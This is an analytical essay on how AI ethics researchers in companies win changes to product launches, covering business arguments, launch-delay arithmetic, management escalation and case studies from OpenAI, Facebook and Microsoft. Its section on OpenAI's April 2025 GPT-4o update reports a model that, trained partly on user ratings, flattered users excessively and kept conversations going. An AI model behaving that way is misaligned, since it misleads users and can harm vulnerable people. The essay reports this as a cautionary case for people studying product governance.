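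5. It builds the measure into the company's A/B testing platform. Engineers who test a change now see the fairness figure next to the business figures without having to ask for it.

Suppose a product team then tests a new search feature. Time spent in the app rises by 2%, but the gap in search success rates between speakers of the best-served and worst-served languages grows from 3 to 5 percentage points. The platform displays both results, and the team can launch anyway. Its quarterly goals include time spent but probably not the gap, and nobody has decided how large a gap is too large.

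The tool cannot change a launch by itself, just as the Google code checker could comment on a programmer's work but not block it. The number changes a launch only if the product team cares about it, a manager includes it in the team's goals, or somebody has the power to hold the release.

The tool is still worth having because it reaches teams that the researchers would never have time to visit, and it is more likely than a personal relationship to survive a reorganisation. One product manager in Deng and colleagues' study had engineers' models scored from 1 to 10, with low scores for those without any explainability or fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores". But teams can end up focusing on the score instead of the problem it was meant to represent. Another product manager found such numbers very helpful for talking to engineers, but admitted that they were often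 an inaccurate stand-in for the harm and lost much of the nuance.

### Why measuring is easier than fixing

Researchers do most of the work of measuring a problem, often by extending tests the product team already runs, and the team can decide later what the results mean. Fixing the problem takes engineers away from building a feature that counts towards their goals, and it may delay the launch or make the product less attractive to some users. The product team faces these drawbacks immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to users and is hard to demonstrate. One interviewee said the case for ethics work is "not the same as" promising to add 20% to a team's main metric by the end of the quarter.

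Shah told Wiblin that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, following instructions and working in many languages, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage several of the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to change, but they can't solve every problem. He advises anyone proposing a safety change to spell out exactly what the company should do and why it won't harm the other requirements.

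A researcher can make a fix easier to accept by doing some of the product team's work in advance. If an AI assistant is giving bad medical advice three weeks before launch, for example, the researcher could bring a working filter, test results showing that it catches most of the bad conversations, and a count of the harmless ones it blocks. The product manager would then need to approve a specific change with known drawbacks instead of an open-ended investigation.

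Product teams may use only quick fixes. An applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study thought product teams would choose "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved. Another interviewee said a company-wide list of blocked terms, introduced before public demonstrations, broke other systems. Such fixes don't change the underlying model or data, so the same problem can come back in the next product.

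Product teams can resist even measurement when they have to provide the access it requires. One ethics team couldn't get a system connection that matched what users would experience, so it had to write its own programs to collect the product's outputs.

Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so their accounts are better evidence of what researchers do than of what their work changes.

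### Inside the product team or outside it

Firms can put researchers in a central team or inside product teams. In 2021, VentureBeat asked several people who had led AI ethics work about this choice. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru until the previous winter, called it one of the field's "fundamental tensions".

Placing researchers inside product teams tends to give them better access. They can see plans early, look at data and prototypes, and find many more chances to do the small jobs that made Huising's health physicists welcome. But working close to a product team doesn't guarantee access. A product manager working on ethics inside a machine learning product group told Ahlawat and colleagues that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. An applied scientist's team tried several close collaborations with product teams and got different levels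 of visibility and support each time.

A central team is more independent, because its members can criticise a product without criticising their own manager's work. Gebru thought researchers should be able to disagree openly with their company, and cited Microsoft's research division as a good example. She also saw that a company could point to such a team as proof of concern while ignoring its findings. She preferred to have researchers both in central teams and in product teams, though she added that "there's no real independence anywhere". Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes narrowed their requests in advance because they could guess how the product team would respond. Anyone who depends on cooperation may do this, but the temptation is probably stronger for researchers inside a product team, who have to work with the same people on the next release.

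It is harder to say which arrangement survives longer, because these interview studies don't compare the two. A central team is an obvious target for cost cuts because it has a budget and no product revenue. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs shortly before the study or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee while informally asking a volunteer to continue some of the work. Researchers inside product teams are less visible in a budget, but a manager can move them to ordinary product work without closing a team.

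Some companies combine the two. In 2021 Salesforce moved its ethics office from its Office of Equality into the product organisation. Sony set up a research team to develop methods, and a separate ethics office at headquarters that was partly built into the company's existing compliance procedures. Product teams had to submit information about their AI products to that office, which began assessing them at the planning stage. Sony's arrangement has the clearer logic, because the office doesn't have to rely on personal contacts to learn about products and the researchers don't have to spend their time processing forms. Both arrangements were new when VentureBeat described them, so it was too early to tell whether they resolved the tension.

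### Who should make the final trade-off

Ahlawat and colleagues count nine of their 26 interviewees as believing that someone else should decide product trade-offs, partly because researchers lack the background to do so. Some of the nine may only have been describing the limits of their role.

The need for somebody to weigh a risk against usefulness, cost and delay is one reason for this view, but there are others. A fairness researcher knows about one kind of harm, and the product may also have security, privacy and accessibility problems that need the same engineers' time. Some harms are also hard to predict before people use a product, so a few interviewees were willing to release an openly experimental version and learn from it. Mitchell told VentureBeat that, within a company, profit is one more value to weigh.

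All this assumes that the product manager will weigh the harm fairly, which the incentives that Ali and colleagues describe make doubtful. The firm judges the manager on the launch, while much of the harm may fall on people whose complaints never reach the team. Interviewees working on generative AI at different companies said that staff already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after a release, but nobody had made them a priority. In some cases that may have been reasonable, since the companies also debated how much risk to accept. But without a record of who knew what and why they went ahead, it is hard to tell whether a company accepted a risk deliberately or neglected it.

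Managers may also never hear about the harm. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He said that a small team couldn't audit every product, that launches already went through review, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

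One safeguard would be to make product managers read the researcher's finding and give a written reason for launching anyway. They would still make the decision, but they could no longer ignore the finding. Ali goes further and argues that ethics teams need the authority to require fixes before release. The disagreement matters most when a team should leave something out. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees recalled a case where the best solution was not to use AI for a feature at all. A researcher whose influence depends on helping a team build a better product will find that very hard to recommend, and a product manager has little reason to reach the same conclusion alone.

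## Appealing to the company's own interest

Researchers can also argue that taking their advice would benefit the company, which a product manager can accept without caring about ethics. One argument is that the work makes the product more advanced. For example, customers may pay more for an assistant that stays accurate forty messages into a conversation about medication. Another is that the work prevents public embarrassment, such as a widely shared screenshot of the assistant encouraging a patient to stop taking heart pills.

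### Arguments that have worked

Ahlawat and colleagues found that their interviewees presented ethical concerns as legal problems, product quality problems or responses to a public relations crisis.

Legal arguments changed what product teams worked on more than any other kind. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had whole teams documenting their models or making ad delivery fairer because of laws that existed or seemed likely. Most warnings about AI are speculative, but an executive can tell from a legal warning who will object and roughly what it will cost.

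Interviewees who appealed to product quality looked for changes that would help both users and the business. At social media companies, they promoted fairness fixes that would "still keep people on the platform or ideally actually improve their engagement". Some chose this language to avoid an argument about values. Others believed that an ethical product is one that works properly for everybody. Several saw false or abusive output as an obstacle to selling language models.

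Researchers have the most control during a crisis, though only temporarily. During elections and public unrest, or after bad press, companies asked ethics teams to act fast and let them do what they thought necessary. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during such periods, and it later grew into a broader project.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, looked for successes. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, including banks, manufacturers and small software firms, about what had led their employers to give responsible AI more priority. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press, but good press hardly mattered. One said that pointing to other companies' failures worked best, and a few used a public database of AI incidents to find examples. Another explained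 that even a weak lawsuit can worry a company because it may have to hand over embarrassing internal documents.

Fear of the press can also backfire. One participant's company was working on responsible AI but was too scared of criticism to talk about it or introduce anything the public could see.

Another argument is that responsible AI sets a company apart from its rivals. Seven participants said that news of other firms mistreating or getting rid of their responsible AI teams had given companies a reason to do better. One added that it is easier to compete with larger firms on responsibility than on generative AI, which takes enormous computing resources. But another pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so a company can claim to be responsible without doing much. This argument is probably more useful for getting money for a published set of principles than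 for postponing a launch.

Wang and colleagues asked about successes, so their study offers many arguments to try but is weak evidence of how often any of them works.

### Minimum viable ethics

Product teams often release a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that users can try. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of relying on the company's interest "minimum viable ethics", meaning that the company does very little beyond what the law, product quality or a scandal requires. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem poses no near-term legal risk to the company and fixing it would make the product perform much worse, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

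Work on problems that affect few users is hard to justify as serving the company's interest. An engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not advance its main goals. Legal work can also crowd out other work. One team helped users understand AI systems until the company moved it to compliance, and a member felt that it now served the business more than the users.

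The legal argument has another weakness, which Ahlawat and colleagues draw from Ari Waldman's privacy research. When a law is vague, the companies it regulates get to interpret it, and courts may later accept their procedures and paperwork as compliance. A researcher who persuades a company by citing such a law may therefore get it to fill out an assessment form without making the product safer.

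Sometimes a harmful fix serves the company's interest. Blocking output that contains certain identity terms makes offensive answers less likely, but it also removes mentions of the people those terms describe. At one company, executives wanted to cut all civic and political content to keep users entertained, and an integrity team had to explain that some of it was valuable.

People who know these limits still make business arguments, and Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) explain why in *Owning Ethics*. They interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at established technology companies. Many had absorbed what they call market fundamentalism, the belief that an unencumbered market will reward the best solutions. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A senior research leader thought an ethics process had to add value without becoming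 a roadblock, since nobody had to follow it. An executive feared that a company would be at a disadvantage if it obeyed rules that didn't formally exist. People who think this way tend to drop costly proposals before anyone has rejected them.

Emanuel Moss said at a seminar reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that "work exactly as intended". A researcher can easily present a bug as a quality problem, but a feature that keeps people scrolling by making them angry succeeds by the company's own measure, so the researcher has to argue that the measure is wrong.

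Business arguments can also strengthen the goals that caused the problem. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study told a team that wanted as much data as possible that a more transparent product would get people to talk more and so produce more data. This may have made the product somewhat more transparent, but it meant accepting the team's wish to collect as much personal data as possible.

Moral arguments can work too, and another participant found that appealing to colleagues' morals often did. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat companies as profit-seekers in order to study the worst case, but they don't believe that profit is the only motive and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A researcher who has only made the business case will be in a weak position when a fix costs the company money.

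### When a delay pays

A simple inequality shows where the appeal to the company's interest stops working. Let p be the chance that a launch causes some harm, L the company's own loss if it does, and C the cost of delaying the launch to fix the problem. A company that considers only its own money will delay if

p × L > C

If H is the total harm to everyone, including the company, a delay is better overall if

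p × H > C

Suppose a launch has a 2% chance of causing harm. If it did, the total harm would be $3 billion and the company would lose $200 million. Delaying the launch would cost $20 million. The company's expected loss from launching is $4 million, less than the cost of delay, so it launches. The expected total harm is $60 million, three times the cost of delay.

The company would delay only if the chance of harm were above 10%, but a delay is better overall whenever that chance is above 0.67%. Between those figures, an honest business case supports launching. If a researcher's best estimate is 2%, stronger evidence for that estimate won't make a delay in the company's interest.

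The researcher could instead try to change the company's estimate of its own loss or the cost of the delay. At a 2% chance, the company would delay if its loss were more than $1 billion or if the delay cost less than $4 million. Reducing the cost is often more realistic. A researcher who brings a working filter, for example, needs less of the team's time. One of Wang and colleagues' participants used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay for a fixed number of weeks and work on the problem. Teams liked knowing the end date, although it was hard to make sure they put in the effort. The argument about a more advanced product also concerns the cost of the delay. If the fix would bring in more than $16 million, the net cost would fall below $4 million.

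The product manager could fairly question two of the example's assumptions. The first is that the delay removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, p should be the reduction in the chance of harm, and this delay would be worthwhile overall only if it removed more than a third of the risk. The second is that users lose nothing by waiting. If waiting cost them more than $40 million, launching on time would be better.

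Small risks add up across launches. If a company makes 50 launches, each with an independent 2% chance of going badly wrong, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will, even though each launch made financial sense. Metcalf and colleagues compare ethical risk at technology companies to Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Vaughan found that engineers and managers followed their risk procedures and gradually came to accept repeated signs of trouble as normal.

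### Why the gap can be much wider

Competition makes a delay more expensive for the company. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, describe a race in which one developer spends less on safety to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, so waiting would cost the company another $40 million in lost business. If the rival's product is just as good and no more dangerous, the rival gains what the company loses, so the $40 million doesn't count against the delay overall.

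This argument depends on going first being a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Later entrants can learn from the first company's mistakes and know more about the market and the rules. An executive who says that a delay would hand the market to a rival is making a forecast, and a researcher can reasonably ask for evidence.

Uncertainty also widens the gap. The product team can calculate the revenue it would lose from a delay, but the chance of harm is often a guess, and Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that many product leaders dismissed such harms as hypothetical. An executive who treats an unproven harm as impossible has no reason to delay a launch to prevent it, however large the potential loss. But uncertainty isn't a reason to lower an estimate, because the harm could be more likely than the researcher thinks as well as less likely.

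The company's loss also depends on whether anyone traces the harm to it. Askell and colleagues cite people losing trust in online sources, a harm so widespread that it may be impossible to hold any one company responsible. If the chance of anyone tracing the harm to the company were only one in four, its expected loss in the example would fall from $4 million to $1 million.

| Situation | The company delays if the chance of harm is above | A delay is better overall if the chance is above |
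|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 0.67% |
| A rival would take $40 million of business | 30% | 0.67% |
| One in four chance of tracing the harm | 40% | 0.67% |
| Both | Never | 0.67% |

In the last row, even if harm were certain, the company's expected cost would be $50 million, less than the $60 million cost of waiting.

The people a product harms may not be its customers. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the person who bought the car. Courts buy software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the defendants bear the consequences of any bias in it. Pedestrians and defendants can sue or complain, but they can't switch to another product as a customer could.

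A company's potential loss from a catastrophe is also limited, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, the company would bear at most a tenth of the loss. It would still have a strong reason to be careful, since a 2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, but it would spend far less on prevention than the danger warrants. The person making the decision may have even less at stake than the company, especially if their bonus depends on the launch.

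### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. Appealing to the company's own interest should have been easy here, because the update's flaw made the product worse and embarrassed the company.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company. In A/B tests, users who got a new version of ChatGPT were more likely to return daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

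Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests, though it isn't clear whether the people who approved the launch had read it.

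The good numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. A model that has learned to please users will probably score well on that measure. A researcher could have raised this as a measurement problem, without mentioning ethics.

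After users publicly mocked the update's flattery, OpenAI withdrew it within days to protect its reputation. But the company went back to a version from March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

Slower harms attracted less attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis, but they do point to a problem with the measure, which counted it as success when some of these people came back every day for hours. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more.

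OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Outside experts found it safer for people in distress, but some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had accepted some commercial cost for a safer product, but within about two months it was under urgent pressure to win users back.

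### Facebook's ranking changes

Staff at Facebook knew that the fixes they proposed would reduce a number executives cared about. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change from leaked documents. The internal scoring system gave a like one point, a reaction five and a significant comment 30. Facebook said the aim was to improve users' well-being, but it was also worried because people were commenting and sharing less. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

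Facebook data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties told the company's researchers that attacks now did best, and one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The data scientists appealed to the company's interest, and one called the problem "an increasing liability".

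One of several fixes they proposed was to remove a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health content reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it. She wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

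That condition ruled out changes that would significantly reduce engagement, however much they benefited users or the public. A ranking change that permanently lowers engagement is also harder to get approved than a delay, because it loses the company money every month rather than once.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook staff changed the product, but only as far as they could without reducing use. Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained an algorithm to recognise such posts and show them less prominently. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger group of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often they visited, and the company approved it.

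Facebook denied that it put growth first. Its head of global policy management said, according to Fortune (2021), "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety." A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. Engagement could still have been decisive in particular cases, and both Stepanov's memo and the internal summary of the experiment cite it as a reason. Another spokesman argued that some political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good reason not to blame the algorithm for all of them, but it doesn't address the narrower finding about false and violent posts.

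The trade-off was probably real. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises a later experiment in which removing reshared posts from people's feeds greatly reduced what they saw from untrustworthy sources, but also reduced their clicks and reactions. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has for years warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Better measurement might have shown OpenAI's executives that the update was bad for the company, whereas measurement at Facebook confirmed that a stronger fix would reduce engagement.

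Outside events did more to change how Facebook judged its own interest. Days after the November 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep the calmer feed, but the executive responsible said the change had always been temporary. In August 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol and surveys of users, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Zuckerberg had declined to extend a similar fix more than a year earlier.

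### When interests have aligned

Defenders of the business case can reply that reputation, liability and customers' choices make companies careful. Askell and colleagues argue that if customers can tell how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. Like technology firms, drug companies gain a lot from being first to market. According to the paper, the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, lawsuits and the market make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

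Two of Wang and colleagues' participants worked at companies whose customers had a direct reason to care about flaws and could leave. One, at a bank, said people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. The other worked at a small company in the hiring business, whose customers included small firms that couldn't risk using biased systems, and said the company would make no profit without their trust. The conditions at OpenAI were similar, since users noticed the flattery at once and the company could easily reverse the update.

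Companies sometimes ask for rules that would bring their interests closer to the public's. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to reduce the risks of misuse. Askell and colleagues use facial recognition as an example of a market in which safeguards may not pay for themselves if a company isn't liable for the harm. A rule that also binds competitors removes much of the disadvantage of going first on safety, so executives may support it even when they wouldn't accept the same requirements alone. New laws and audits can therefore strengthen a researcher's business case. But several of Wang and colleagues' participants said regulation hampered their work, for example by restricting the data on sensitive characteristics that they needed to measure unfairness.

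A hospital that bought an assistant that agrees with people who want to stop their medication would probably test it on such conversations and could cancel the contract. People using the same assistant in a messaging app might enjoy the agreement and give it a good rating, and the company might first hear about the harm from a relative or a lawyer, months after the launch.

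## Taking a concern up the management hierarchy

If none of these arguments persuades the product manager, the researcher can take the concern to someone more senior. The people who then handle it did not run the test and have other business to raise with their own bosses.

### From the product manager to the board

The product manager gets the fullest version of the concern. For the assistant that agrees with people who want to stop their medicine, the product manager can read the transcripts, try the conversations and question the researcher. If the two settle the matter informally, the product manager keeps the launch date and doesn't have to explain a problem to an executive, and the researcher may get a filter within days, but there is often no record of what they agreed.

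If the researcher and the product team can't agree, the researcher usually goes to their own manager, who has to decide whether the finding is worth a quarrel with another department. The manager will need that department's cooperation on the next product, and so may accept a promise to fix the problem after launch. If the manager does take the concern further, they will probably send their superiors a summary of a page or less. It leaves out the transcripts, which are the researcher's best means of convincing anyone.

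The first executive who oversees both groups hears a summary from each side, perhaps in a few minutes of a meeting about the whole launch. Executives like their managers to settle disagreements beforehand, so the managers look for a sentence both can accept, such as "known issue in long conversations, fix in progress". The sentence may be true, but the executive can't tell from it that the researcher expects people to get hurt, or that anyone disagreed.

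Some firms also have a review committee, usually alongside the management chain rather than above it. The committee gets a form and test results, so more of the evidence reaches it, but a harm that doesn't fit any question on the form may be left out. Its members have less at stake in the launch date than the product team. They also have other cases waiting, so they have a reason to approve a product quickly on conditions the team already planned to meet.

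A chief executive hears about a launch problem mainly when the executives below can't agree or don't want to take responsibility alone. Those executives have a reason to settle disputes themselves, because one that reaches the chief executive can make them look unable to run their own departments. When a concern does get to the chief executive, it is presented as one side of a choice, with a monetary figure for the cost of delay and a brief description of the harm. Anna Stepanov's proposal at Facebook reached the chief executive, who set the condition that it must not significantly reduce engagement.

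The board of directors meets a few times a year and works from papers that management prepares. It is more likely to hear how a safety programme is going than to discuss a single AI assistant. Some AI developers' safety frameworks give a board committee a role in launch decisions, but an ordinary product concern will probably reach the board after the launch, if at all.

### How much gets through

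Most concerns can get lost on the way up the hierarchy even if every manager passes on most of what they hear. If a concern has to go through four managers, and each independently has a 70% chance of passing it on, it has about a 24% chance of reaching the top (0.7⁴). For half of concerns to reach the top, each manager would have to pass on about 84% of them.

Real managers don't decide independently. Strong evidence is likely to persuade all four and weak evidence none, so the true figure would be somewhat above 24%. But the concerns that reach the chief executive may have been weakened along the way. If each manager describes the risk as 20% smaller than they heard it, the chief executive hears of a risk about 41% as large as the researcher estimated. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several older studies in which subordinates played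 down bad news when reporting upwards. People who wanted promotion or didn't trust their boss seemed to do this most, although the evidence is inconsistent.

Managers have good reasons to filter the concerns they pass up. An executive who received every concern would have little time to examine each one. A manager may know that another team is already fixing the problem, or that the finding came from an old version of the product. Managers can also protect a researcher's reputation by sending a weak finding back for more tests before an executive sees it.

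How well this works depends on whether managers can recognise a serious concern. In the example below, researchers raise 100 concerns, of which 10 are serious, and four managers filter them in turn.

| Each manager passes on | Serious concerns that reach the top | Minor concerns that reach the top |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 90 |
| 70% of all concerns | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| 90% of serious ones, 50% of minor ones | 6.6 | 5.6 |

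If managers can tell serious concerns from the rest, about 12 of the original 100 reach the chief executive, and more than half of those are serious. This shorter list is far more useful than the full 100, though it leaves out about a third of the serious concerns.

Managers may filter concerns by how inconvenient they are. If each of four managers in a chain passes on 90% of the problems that are easy to fix and 50% of those that threaten a launch date, about 66% of the easy problems reach the top, but only 6% of the ones that threaten the launch. The chief executive sees a short, sensible-looking list whether or not managers filter this way. A firm could check by having managers log each concern they settle, with the reason, and reading a random sample of the log.

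### Why people keep quiet

The person who notices a problem is the first to decide whether to raise it. In an early study of what employees don't tell their bosses, now more than twenty years old, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals while studying part time for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half were generally comfortable raising concerns at work.

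The most common subject was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, which 37.5% mentioned. Ethics or fairness came up in 20% of the interviews and disagreement with company decisions in 22.5%. Interviewees gave these reasons, among others, for staying silent:

- Other people might see them as a troublemaker or complainer (30%).
- They might damage a relationship they relied on (27.5%).
- Speaking up would make no difference (25%).
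- They might lose their job or a promotion (22.5%).

The first two reasons matter especially to researchers, whose influence depends on other people's cooperation. One interviewee said that once colleagues label someone difficult to work with, that person finds it very hard to get any work done. A researcher with that label may stop hearing about launches in time to test them.

The sample was only 40 people, all volunteers from four classes at one university, so the 85% isn't an estimate for employees in general. It also includes people who had kept quiet only once. More tellingly, 26 of the 34 who had kept quiet thought their colleagues felt equally unable to speak about the same issue, so an executive may be unaware of a problem that everyone else in the department knows about.

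Managers also have bosses, so they have the same reasons to keep quiet as researchers do. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. A researcher who raises a concern with one of the other 71% may get it no further than that manager.

Research on why employees speak up or stay silent has grown a great deal. Elizabeth Morrison's review, summarised in Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, drew on 158 papers from 2014 to 2021. SIOP's *The Bridge*, from the American professional body for workplace psychologists, reports some evidence that apathy may be a more common reason for silence than fear. If so, promising not to punish people won't be enough to make them speak. They also need to see that an earlier warning changed something, or at least got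 a reasoned answer.

### What engineers feel able to do

Software engineers might seem better placed than researchers to influence a launch, because a company can't release a product that nobody will build. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports what engineers did about their own ethical concerns, based on 115 survey responses collected between May and August 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. Respondents volunteered, and only 35 worked at firms with 1,000 or more staff, so the study can't show how common any experience is, but it describes in detail what happened to particular concerns.

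The outcome depended heavily on how much of the business a concern called into question. One engineer reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. There had recently been several well-known crane accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. An engineer at a payday lender said "You're actually asking to shut down the business" and had no fix to propose, because the objection was to the lending itself.

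Engineers often proposed workable fixes that managers refused. One was told to build an app to track employees' locations, which most of them would install on their personal phones. He suggested switching the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work. Another engineer worried that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

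Refusing to do the work sometimes worked after argument had failed. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Refusing gives less leverage to a researcher who only tests a product, because the engineers can finish it without them.

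Some of Widder and colleagues' participants said that friendly bosses could also make objecting harder. One found it easier to take a concern further while working remotely, because he felt less attached to his manager. Spending years building good relationships with product teams may similarly make researchers reluctant to take a concern to a product manager's boss.

*Who Governs the Builders?*, a recent British study, reached a similar conclusion about engineers who build AI, describing their position as "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Alessia Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate output and unfair automated decisions, according to The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by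 AI* (2026). Many also described safeguards they wanted but couldn't introduce. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance work and rewards for speed, and Vlasceanu said that raising concerns harmed them professionally.

Vlasceanu concludes that more ethics training for individual engineers won't make the difference. The university's announcement doesn't give the number or dates of the interviews, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies, and engineers who agree to talk about ethics may care about it more than most. The team plans a larger survey. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, in which 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool for surveilling citizens. Some of them may have thought such a tool justified. Still, more than half of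 those surveyed had regretted the social impact of something they had worked on for their current employer, so evidently many developers carry on despite misgivings.

### When the launch date decides

A concern can fail because it arrives too late, even if every manager supports it. If a researcher raises one three weeks before a launch, 15 working days remain. If each of four managers takes four working days to read the concern, discuss it and pass it on, it reaches the top on day 16, after the launch. If the press announcement goes out a week before the launch, only two of the managers will have dealt with the concern by then.

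A manager who asks for more data, or puts the subject on next week's agenda, has therefore helped to approve the launch, whether or not they meant to. Managers can also avoid responsibility this way, since nobody has to say no. A researcher can save time by telling several managers at once, or by agreeing with the product manager to go to the executive together if they haven't settled the matter within two days.

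Direct access to an executive helps more. If the researcher in the example can go straight to the fourth manager, the chance that the concern reaches the top rises from 24% to 70%, and the wait falls from 16 working days to four. The executive can also look at a transcript and ask how sure the researcher is. Managers who know that a researcher has this access have a reason to pass on bad news before their boss hears it from someone else.

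Access to executives doesn't guarantee their sympathy, though. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents said an open-door policy and easy one-to-one time with executives had made it easier to act, but also that people higher up had suggested discussing ethics was a waste of time. Another respondent raised concerns with executives, started a discussion group among employees, saw no progress and left.

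Going over a manager's head can also damage the researcher's relationship with that manager. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees stayed quiet because speaking up would put her boss "in a bad position" and he would feel she was snitching on him. Regular meetings between researchers and an executive reduce this problem because researchers can mention concerns there without making a special complaint.

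### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a route that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Product teams have to report an AI system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets one of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
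- It could restrict or undermine people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public spaces could if they discouraged protest.

An assistant that encourages people to stop taking their medicine seems to meet the injury criterion. At a company with this rule, the researcher would only have to show that the criterion applied, rather than convince four managers that the problem deserved attention.

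The reviewers belong to the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, which works with product teams on each case. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists engineering, cybersecurity, product management, social science and law among their backgrounds. A panel of other specialists from across the company advises on difficult questions, such as those about human rights. The review produces requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules for AI.

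One case concerned Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The main risk was that the draft wouldn't match what the radiologist had found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team kept the feature off unless a radiologist turned it on, and made it impossible to add a draft to a patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

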